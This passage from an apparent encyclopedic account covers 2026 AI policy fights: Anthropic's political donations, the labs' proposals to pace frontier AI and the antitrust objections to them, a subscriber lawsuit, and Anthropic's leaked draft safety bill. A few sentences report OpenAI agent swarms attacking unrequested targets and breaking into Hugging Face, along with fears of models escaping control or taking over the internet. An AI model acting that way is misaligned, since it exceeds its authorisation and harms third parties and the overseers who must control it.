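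Anthropic (2026) says that Public First Action can't use either gift to influence an election. This is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. If a group plans to spend $20 million from other donors on public education, and a company gives it another $20 million for education only, the group can move the original $20 million into campaigns. The company has then in effect paid for those campaigns. Readers could also easily miss the restriction, since Birnbaum reported the first gift under the headline *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*.

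Anthropic said it gave because it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments made AI policy, Capital Brief reported. Public First's purpose explains why the advocates accepted. Its organizers say donors are reacting to super PACs that attack candidates who favor regulation, and a group that wants to defend such candidates against a $100 million opponent needs very large donors. Few people outside the technology industry care about AI policy and can give on that scale. The money could still do harm. During the Bores race, a reporter for The Verge wondered whether any corporate influence would be a liability for a candidate, even from the "good guys" of AI.

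By the same standard, Leading the Future depends more on donors with a stake in AI regulation than Public First does. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans together gave it $75 million, and all four stood to gain from lighter rules.

Public First Action's dependence on Anthropic would matter most if the group supported a rule because it helped the company, or kept quiet about a rule the company disliked. No such case is publicly known. When Anthropic announced its second gift, it said that governments should be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Such a power would go well beyond SB 53 and is close to the one Altman asked the Senate to create in 2023. It would apply to Anthropic's own models but could also keep a rival's models off the market, so a group that takes Anthropic's money and campaigns for it should expect questions about whom it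 would protect.

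## The labs' proposals to slow AI and the antitrust objection, 2026

Frontier labs including Anthropic were asking for tougher rules in the summer of 2026, and by September they were also discussing how to slow down together. This revived the capture charge in its original form. In 2024 and 2025, accusers had to explain why the biggest companies kept fighting safety bills that supposedly protected them. Now the leaders of four rival companies had publicly backed slower progress, and one of them wanted an antitrust exemption.

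### From testing models to pacing them

On July 14, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The industry would fund the body and the federal government would oversee it. Developers would submit models for review voluntarily at first, but the reviews could later become a condition of market access, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*.

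Amodei had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves far too slowly for AI. He wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. On July 27 he called for mandatory safety testing. He also wanted tighter controls on chips and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), both of which help Chinese developers build open-weight models. Altman preferred an American-led international forum, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

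These plans governed which models a company could release. A petition signed by more than 1,200 frontier-lab employees on July 28 instead asked Washington to create international tools for slowing AI if it began to advance beyond human control, Axios reported.

On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said that he now wanted to slow down too. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior, but that an extra year or two would now be valuable. His plan had three steps:

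1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access that employees have.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies. Antitrust lawyers are worried about the second step.

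On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would control the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

That same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They and Ilya Sutskever had already suggested, in a May 2023 OpenAI post on superintelligence, that companies could agree to cap how much AI capability grows each year.

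### Whom each proposal would bind

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, July | Developers that volunteer, and later perhaps anyone selling a frontier model | An industry-funded body under federal oversight |
| Amodei, June and July | Developers of the most capable models | A federal agency |
| Altman's international forum | Countries and companies that want access to frontier models and markets | An American-led organization |
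| Amodei's evaluators, September | Anthropic, and other frontier companies if governments require it | Evaluators would check and report, but companies would still decide |
| Amodei's common limits, September | Frontier companies in democratic countries | The companies, with government support |
| Altman and Brockman, November | The labs that agree | The labs |
| Amodei's outline of a law, November | Frontier developers | Congress |

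Altman's position on who should decide when to slow AI is not entirely clear. In July, according to Axios, he wanted the government to hold the tools for pacing AI and to decide when to use them. In September he said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. These positions are compatible if he saw the labs' agreement as a stopgap, but the law could easily end up modeled on it.

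### How to measure a limit

Altman and Brockman's proposal needs a number that every lab can calculate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words (strictly, fragments of words) that actually came next. For example, if a model gave the next four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the fourth root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4.

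Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on December 4 in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks.

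The last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at a job without making it any better at predicting text, so a lab could stay within a perplexity limit while its models kept becoming more powerful. A lab that gets most of its progress from reinforcement learning would also be less constrained by such a limit than one that gets it from training on more text. Each company therefore has a commercial reason to favor one measure over another, whatever it believes about safety.

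### Why an agreement to slow down resembles a cartel

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as agreements to fix prices or cut output, as illegal without asking whether anyone was harmed. They judge most others by the "rule of reason," weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it.

If every bakery in a town agrees to bake less bread, the price goes up. An agreement among the labs to slow AI would also give customers a worse deal, even though the labs would not be selling less of anything. People subscribe to a chatbot partly because it keeps getting better, and they would be paying the same monthly fee for slower improvement.

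Suppose two labs each have revenue of $10 billion a year and spend $4 billion of it on developing new models. A lab that slows down saves $2 billion, but if its rival keeps racing, it also loses $5 billion of business to that rival. One lab's annual profit then depends on what both of them do:

| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Lab races | $6 billion | $11 billion |
| Lab slows down | $3 billion | $8 billion |

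A lab earns $3 billion more by racing than by slowing down, whatever its rival does. But each lab earns $2 billion more if both slow down than if both race. Members of any cartel face this choice, and antitrust law is meant to keep them competing because competition benefits their customers.

Amodei's argument for coordination has the same structure, except that he thinks the race also endangers everyone else. A slowdown could therefore make the world safer and the labs richer. He wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." He meant this to reassure people who worry about American competitiveness, but a cartel offers its members the same benefit.

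Safety is an old justification for restricting competition, and courts have been skeptical of it. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978, holding that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful has to persuade Congress. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using what they had presented as a joint effort against smog to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled without a trial. The labs' proposals closely resemble the conduct alleged in that case, except that the carmakers were accused of delaying a safety improvement, while the labs say they want to slow a dangerous technology.

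### Why the labs would also need a rule

A cartel doesn't last if outsiders can undercut it. The conservative columnist Erick Erickson writes in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leading labs slowed to half speed while open developers continued at full speed, the open models would catch up in eight months. An agreement could protect the leaders for longer only if something else held back their challengers.

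Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for new regulations. He seems to have had in mind the combined effect of an exemption that would stop the leading companies from competing with each other and regulations that could keep others from competing with them. Godoy (2026) noted in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

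Anthropic answered in a reply on X, archived by The Code, that its preferred form of pacing would slow only the best models and leave developers who are catching up free to continue. Such a limit would shrink the leaders' advantage, so it would work poorly as a cartel agreement. But Amodei's other July proposals, on chips and distillation, would hold back the Chinese developers who were catching up fastest. Those controls have national security justifications, but they would also make a slowdown much less costly for Anthropic.

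### What a waiver would permit

Amodei wrote that for antitrust reasons it would help if the government mediated the labs' discussions or "at least" enabled them. Officials wouldn't have to take part, but they would have to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Under the waiver, the labs could discuss how long to test a model before training a stronger one, for example, without those discussions becoming evidence of a conspiracy. The waiver wouldn't cover discussions of subscription prices.

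The proposals in Congress were narrower still. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill in July that would exempt AI labs from antitrust law when they share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense legislation. An exemption for sharing threat information wouldn't necessarily cover Amodei's second step, because warning a competitor about a new kind of cyberattack is very different from agreeing with it on how fast to improve.

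Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. If so, they were asking for more than the waiver Amodei had described in public. The Trump administration's dismissal of the bid was no surprise. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, had already warned AI companies in April about sharing information and collaborating.

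Even a friendlier administration couldn't have fully protected the labs from antitrust suits. The Justice Department can tell companies in a "business review letter" that it doesn't plan to challenge a particular arrangement, but the letter doesn't stop customers or competitors from suing. Full protection would take an act of Congress. A 1984 law limits damages for companies that register joint research, but companies agreeing to do less research would struggle to qualify.

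In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether the labs needed special protection. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that virtually none of them wanted Congress to write an exemption for AI. The most common answer was that the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but that agency guidance would help. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting agencies accept any loss of competition in exchange for safety, because the same reasoning would apply to any other social goal.

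The Chamber chose these experts, so their answers aren't a survey of the profession, but they suggest that the labs could have done a good deal without a waiver. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also says, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety. Common tests and warnings about attacks are easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to limit progress, and the experts' answers offer little reassurance to a lab that wants to make such an agreement.

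### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026). They seek an injunction and triple damages.

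The plaintiffs relied on public statements rather than leaked emails or secret witnesses. They wrote that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei's essay was the proposal, and favorable replies from Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk were the acceptance. The confirmation came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

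Lehane's remark is the most useful to the plaintiffs, because several weeks of joint work is closer to an agreement than public statements are. Companies don't break the law merely by saying similar things or copying each other, and a chief executive can praise a rival's essay without promising anything. Even with the remark, the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, not just to work on safety, and that subscribers were worse off as a result.

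The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that he knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as proof of intent. But a company that wanted to obey the law would also ask for permission. It is less clear why a company would then go ahead without it, unless it believed its actions were already legal.

The lawsuit doesn't depend on the danger being imaginary. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the most powerful companies controlled its safety. His clients accept that any company may slow down on its own, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law protects lobbying even when competitors do it together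 to hurt a rival, so nobody could have brought a similar case over Altman's 2023 request for licensing.

No ruling on the plaintiffs' claims was public by early December. Class actions of this kind usually take many months to reach a first major ruling.

### Critics on the right and the left

Erickson thinks the clearest evidence of attempted regulatory capture is Amodei's sentence about antitrust. He argues that the head of a dominant company wants the federal government involved because a private conversation about the speed of AI development would be illegal. He also argues that audits favor large companies because an audit's cost is fixed, while legal liability grows with what a product does. He notes that Amodei's essay doesn't mention liability.

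The point about fixed costs is sound, but liability is limited by what a company can pay. A start-up with $50 million in assets that caused a $10 billion disaster could cover at most 0.5% of the damage. Anthropic itself asked California in 2024 to let the state act before harm occurred only in narrow cases, which would have made SB 1047 rely more on penalties afterward.

David Sacks, who had left his White House job by then, told the labs to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel." He also said that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" and therefore not independent. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) makes the financial version of the argument, that Anthropic can't afford to lose its place in an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast.

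Writers on the left were just as suspicious of the labs, but they wanted more regulation. In the New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse," though they thought safety talks could go ahead under the right structure until Washington had better leadership.

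In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), published in his newsletter, also questioned Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf argued that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them, and that METR has no power to punish anybody.

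Erickson and Karpf both distrust the evaluators. Erickson expects them to become gatekeepers who keep start-ups out, while Karpf expects them to have no power over Anthropic. Amodei's September plan supports Karpf's fear more, since the evaluators could only check and report. Erickson's fear would become more realistic if Congress required labs to get the evaluators' approval before releasing a model.

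### Companies that publish their models

In July, before Amodei proposed slowing down, Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued for open models, saying they give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. Four days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future in which a few companies and governments control AI. Mills also cites Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, in an article on how the large labs' safety proposals could shut out smaller competitors.

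These companies have a good reason to worry about Altman and Brockman's proposal in particular. A developer that publishes its model's weights would have to show that its safeguards still work after strangers have tried to remove them. If that is impossible, a limit that closed labs can pass would permanently stop open ones. Whether this is unfair depends on how dangerous models at that level are, a question LeCun and Bengio couldn't settle in 2023. Nvidia has another interest, because it sells chips to companies on both sides and might sell fewer if the race slowed.

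### Coordination or government limits

The best reply to the critics is that a company can't safely leave a race by itself. The employees who signed the July petition cited "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a legal paper from November 2025, had already argued that the race toward superintelligence was a source of danger and proposed legislation and regulatory guidance that would let the labs coordinate. The subscribers' answer, that each company is free to slow down alone, is legally correct but doesn't help much in practice. In the example above, a lab that slowed down alone would lose half its profit, and its rival would carry on.

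But this argument supports a common limit without showing that the companies should set it. Congress could impose one without an agreement between competitors. A legal limit would also apply to labs that refused to join, and elected officials would be accountable for it. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this approach, saying that the major developers had already shown they couldn't be relied on to protect the public and that the government should regulate AI in advance. Amodei also moved toward this approach. In September he wanted the companies to coordinate with government support, and in November he outlined a law.

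Some safety advocates thought even the November plan was far too weak. Lifland (2026) argued this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the effects of advanced AI. He wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Pausing the whole industry would cost Anthropic far more than its own proposal would, so it is hard to describe Lifland as serving the company's interests.

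In 2026 a government limit was mostly hypothetical. The administration had publicly resisted mandatory approval of AI models, although Amodei said its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators across the industry. The labs could reasonably say they had to start somewhere. Critics could reply that companies with this much influence in Washington should use it to get a public rule passed before asking permission to make a private one.

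A government limit would resolve the antitrust objection but not the capture charge. The Civil Aeronautics Board was a government agency, and the airlines benefited greatly from it. If Congress set the pace of AI, the labs would lobby over the metric, the threshold and the exemptions, and they would know more about all three than most legislators. Critics would then have to read the text of a bill, which they were able to do in October, when a draft of Anthropic's bill leaked.

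## Anthropic's leaked draft bill, October 2026

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Until then, most people who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture opposed strict AI rules. Now safety advocates who wanted strict rules complained that Anthropic had written weak ones to suit itself.

### How Anthropic explained the draft

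Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on."

The draft bill was plainly unfinished. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document last edited on September 29. The findings section was empty, some penalties were blanks or bracketed figures, and Anthropic's name did not appear.

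Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave a fuller explanation within days. He said Anthropic wrote the draft because policymakers had asked what its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals from June, would look like as a bill. Anthropic had shared the draft with "a small number of congressional offices" working on AI. The draft left out some things the company wanted, including Amodei's ideas for slowing AI development, which Cimino said were too new to put into a bill.

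Critics could compare the draft with what Anthropic had asked for in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the release of top models "should be blocked or reversed" if they don't meet high standards of safety. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that the company told Congress that same week not to block state AI regulations without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks.

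### What the draft would do

The draft covers anyone who has used more than 10^25 operations to train a model. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53 and matches the one in the EU's AI Act. The largest developers, defined by a second threshold of $500 million in revenue, would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and have outside evaluators assess their models every 180 days.

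The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. If an evaluator thought a model was about to cause a catastrophe, stopping it would take several steps:

1. The evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.
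2. The department would have to petition a federal court in Washington and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's.
3. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
4. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.
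5. If the department won, the court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

No other federal agency or official could suspend a model. States could no longer make their own rules on safety disclosures, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but they would keep their laws on child safety, civil rights, privacy and consumer protection.

### The FRONTIER Act

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced it in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The terms in the right-hand column come from the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

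| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Size test | $500 million in revenue | For outside assessments, over three years: more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Evaluators | Register and certify themselves | Need a license, which the Commerce Department can revoke |
| Harm threshold | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | The same |
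| Who can stop a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later |
| State laws displaced | Disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, plus any power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| Later changes | The Commerce Department cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models | The Commerce Department sets minimum standards and reviews those for safety plans every year |

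Two of the terms that made headlines are the same, or nearly the same, in the leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act. The harm thresholds match, and under both bills the lab hires the organization that assesses it. The bills differ on whether anyone checks that the evaluator is competent and independent.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ most in what happens to a model during a dispute. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue a provisional order that takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. Courts can review that order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issues a final one, which a judge can overturn only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays in use until the government wins in court.

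### What the safety advocates objected to

Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier, said the draft made him "viscerally angry." He pointed out that it directs the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it alone. If a lab earned $10 billion a year from a single model, a 45-day suspension would cost it about $1.2 billion in sales, more than the $1 billion of damage that would justify the suspension. A judge who had found an imminent risk of mass death would probably not ignore that risk, but Calvin was right that the wording favors the lab.

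Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model. No existing federal law was written for that purpose, but states can currently pass one and state courts can try to issue such an order, and the draft would prevent both.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that if anyone can certify themselves as an evaluator and the lab chooses whom to pay, auditors will end up competing to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before 2008, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. Licensing doesn't remove the conflict of interest, since the lab still pays, but an evaluator that could lose its license for missing a danger has a reason to be careful.

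Bullock had said publicly before the leak what he wanted from a federal bill. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he wrote that an earlier version of the Obernolte and Trahan proposal was the best federal framework yet but would do more harm than good because it overrode too many state laws. The sponsors then narrowed the preemption, and a press release carried by Capitol Releases quotes Bullock calling the result "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction." So he was willing to accept some preemption in exchange for strong federal rules, roughly the trade Anthropic said it was offering.

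Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, added that the draft was too rigid. Under it, the Commerce Department could not set standards and the states could not legislate, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim called this rigidity indefensible for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thought AI might fully take over its own improvement the following year. It also contradicted Anthropic's statement, when it endorsed SB 53, that regulators should be able to update the rules.

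But Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on labs' security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running AI newsletter, was most troubled that Anthropic had offered this text at all. People who circulate a bill usually expect to be bargained down. If this was Anthropic's opening position in late September, more than two weeks after Amodei had called for slowing frontier AI development, the company was presumably willing to settle for even less.

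The backlash is also some evidence against the older charge that safety advocates serve the labs. Hashim's list of critics includes Alex Bores, who criticized the draft publicly even though Public First, the network that Anthropic helps fund, had supported his campaign for Congress. But Bores had already lost his primary, and one case doesn't prove that Anthropic's money has no influence on the people it helps.

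### Cimino's reply

Cimino answered four criticisms. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cimino's statement at length and argues with it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it set a very strong federal standard, and that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like." He compared the idea to federal control of nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. He noted that the draft preserved state common law on liability, which lets injured people sue. He added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere.

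He conceded more in this answer than in the other three. He promised to rewrite the preemption language to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz thought this was better than defending the text but objected that the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic's own policy required. Liability is also a poor replacement for the power to stop a model, because people can sue only after the harm has happened.

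Cimino said the power to halt a model is substantial and that officials could abuse it, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard." But he agreed that the standard mustn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He compared the procedure to emergency action over workplace safety and chemical hazards.

Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He also noted that the workplace safety law lets officials get a temporary restraining order without notice. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterward, which he said was already happening. The government had done this with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in what he called a "terrible ad hoc fashion," and he thought a formal procedure with a quick court appeal would be much better.

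**Harm thresholds.** Cimino said the numbers came directly from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them. His defense is consistent, since the FRONTIER Act has the same numbers and Bullock had praised that bill highly. Mowshowitz agreed that the thresholds had always been a compromise. He thought the balance had shifted since the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and gave legislators a real incident to measure a threshold against. A model that seemed about to do $900 million of damage without killing anyone would fall below the threshold in both bills.

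The last complaint was that only Congress could strengthen the rules as AI changed. Hashim reports that Cimino suggested Anthropic would address some of the draft's other problems in future policy proposals. That doesn't answer the criticism, because if Congress passed the draft first, the later proposals would also need Congress's approval.

Stanciuc reports that Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite part of the bill because the preemption wording was "not precise enough." The clearest change in the company's position since then came in November, when Amodei outlined a much stricter law to pace AI development. His outline appeared in an essay, which commits Anthropic to less than the October draft it gave to a congressional office.

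### Whether the draft would keep rivals out

The coverage tests are the first place to look for regulatory capture through strict rules. The draft's compute threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, so it would cover more of Anthropic's smaller competitors.

The revenue test in Anthropic's draft also covers smaller companies, so on this point the draft is harder on mid-sized rivals than the FRONTIER Act, the bill the safety advocates preferred. A developer that had earned $600 million in each of the last three years and spent $3 billion on AI over that time would pass the draft's $500 million test and face the duties meant for the largest labs. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same developer would need a yearly audit of whether it was following its own safety plan, but its three-year revenue of $1.8 billion would be far below the $5 billion that triggers the more demanding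 outside assessments.

The draft would still be nearly useless for keeping competitors out because of the same weak evaluation rules that angered safety advocates. If Bullock is right that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer cheap and undemanding audits, a company with $600 million in revenue could easily buy one. Nobody would need permission to train or release a model, and a start-up with no revenue would escape the heaviest duties, as under SB 53.

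### Whether it would shield Anthropic from the government

Capture by weak rules is the more serious accusation. The draft is stronger than no law, and it goes beyond SB 53 by requiring outside evaluation. But compared with the FRONTIER Act, it makes evaluators less accountable and dangerous models harder to stop, and it leaves regulators unable to adapt. It would also displace state laws in California, New York and Illinois when Hashim expected the states to pass stronger ones.

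Accusers in the earlier episodes rarely met Carpenter and Moss's first requirement, a definite account of the public interest. Critics of this draft could compare it with the FRONTIER Act, which had sponsors from both parties, and with Anthropic's own statements from June, and could name the clauses that fell short of each. This doesn't prove the FRONTIER Act is the right standard. Someone who thinks officials will misuse the power to shut down AI models could reasonably prefer Anthropic's version.

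Anthropic had good reason to think they would. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk," a designation that Faegre Drinker calls unprecedented. On March 26 a federal court in California gave Anthropic a preliminary victory in its challenge to the label. It would make sense for Anthropic to want a judge to decide, since it had fared better in court than with officials.

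Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first, and Hashim thought those interests had won out over its safety concerns. Mowshowitz suspected that the company feared government action against itself more than it worried about whether the government could regulate everyone. Hashim also thought this fear was behind the draft, which he called the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch."

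Fear of the administration explains some of the draft's terms about as well as profit does. The Secretary of Commerce works for the president, and under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could take a model off the market for weeks before any judge considered the evidence. Fear could also explain why the draft doesn't license evaluators or let the department write standards. A hostile department could refuse licenses to evaluators it disliked, and David Sacks had already said that METR wasn't independent of Anthropic. The department could also write a standard that only Claude would fail.

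Fear of Washington doesn't explain two of the draft's terms well. The first would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model, but the states weren't attacking Anthropic, and California had passed the law Anthropic endorsed. Cimino's explanation, that some members of Congress won't vote for a bill without preemption, could account for overriding state disclosure rules. But the FRONTIER Act found sponsors in both parties while leaving states the power to suspend models. The second term tells a judge to weigh the harm of a suspension, but not the danger to the public. Because the judge is independent, adding that danger would give a vindictive president no extra power. Commercial interest, or possibly careless drafting, explains both terms better.

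Anthropic also had more money at stake than in earlier years. On June 1 it filed to sell shares to the public, and it published its June framework while preparing for that sale and fighting the Pentagon in court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Investors would not like a law that let one official switch off the company's main product. Anthropic could have addressed most of that concern without making dangerous models so hard to stop. For example, the bill could have let the Secretary suspend a model for a week and required a judge's approval for anything longer.

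### An attempt at influence

The draft had no sponsor or bill number, and Congress hadn't voted on any part of it, so it was an attempt to influence policy, not yet a case of regulatory capture. It is unusually good evidence of what Anthropic was willing to ask for, because the company wrote the terms in private and then confirmed that it had circulated them.

One report suggests that Anthropic had enough influence to affect legislation. According to a headline carried by Newsquawk, sources told Punchbowl that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. It is unclear from the headline whether the company thought the bill was too strict or too weak, and blocking a weak bill would be the opposite of what its critics accused it of in October.

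The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day of its introduction and was still there in September. If the committee replaced the Secretary's emergency power with a petition to a federal court, or dropped the licenses for evaluators, critics could compare Anthropic's draft with the original and amended bills. They would still need to show that Anthropic caused the change, since other labs might have asked for it too.

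## How widely the charge was believed and what studies of industry influence found

By October 2026, people who wanted strict AI laws and people who wanted hardly any were accusing the same companies of trying to write the rules in their own favor. The accusation began with a few investors and scientists. A British parliamentary committee and an American vice president later took it up, and academics began studying how AI companies influence policy.

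### How the charge reached governments

*Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, calls the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing." The report drew on 41 expert witnesses and more than 900 pages of written evidence. The committee worried that officials who lack technical knowledge would come to depend on a small circle of company experts, but it did not describe a plot. It wanted safeguards against "inadvertent" capture and groupthink as well as lobbying.

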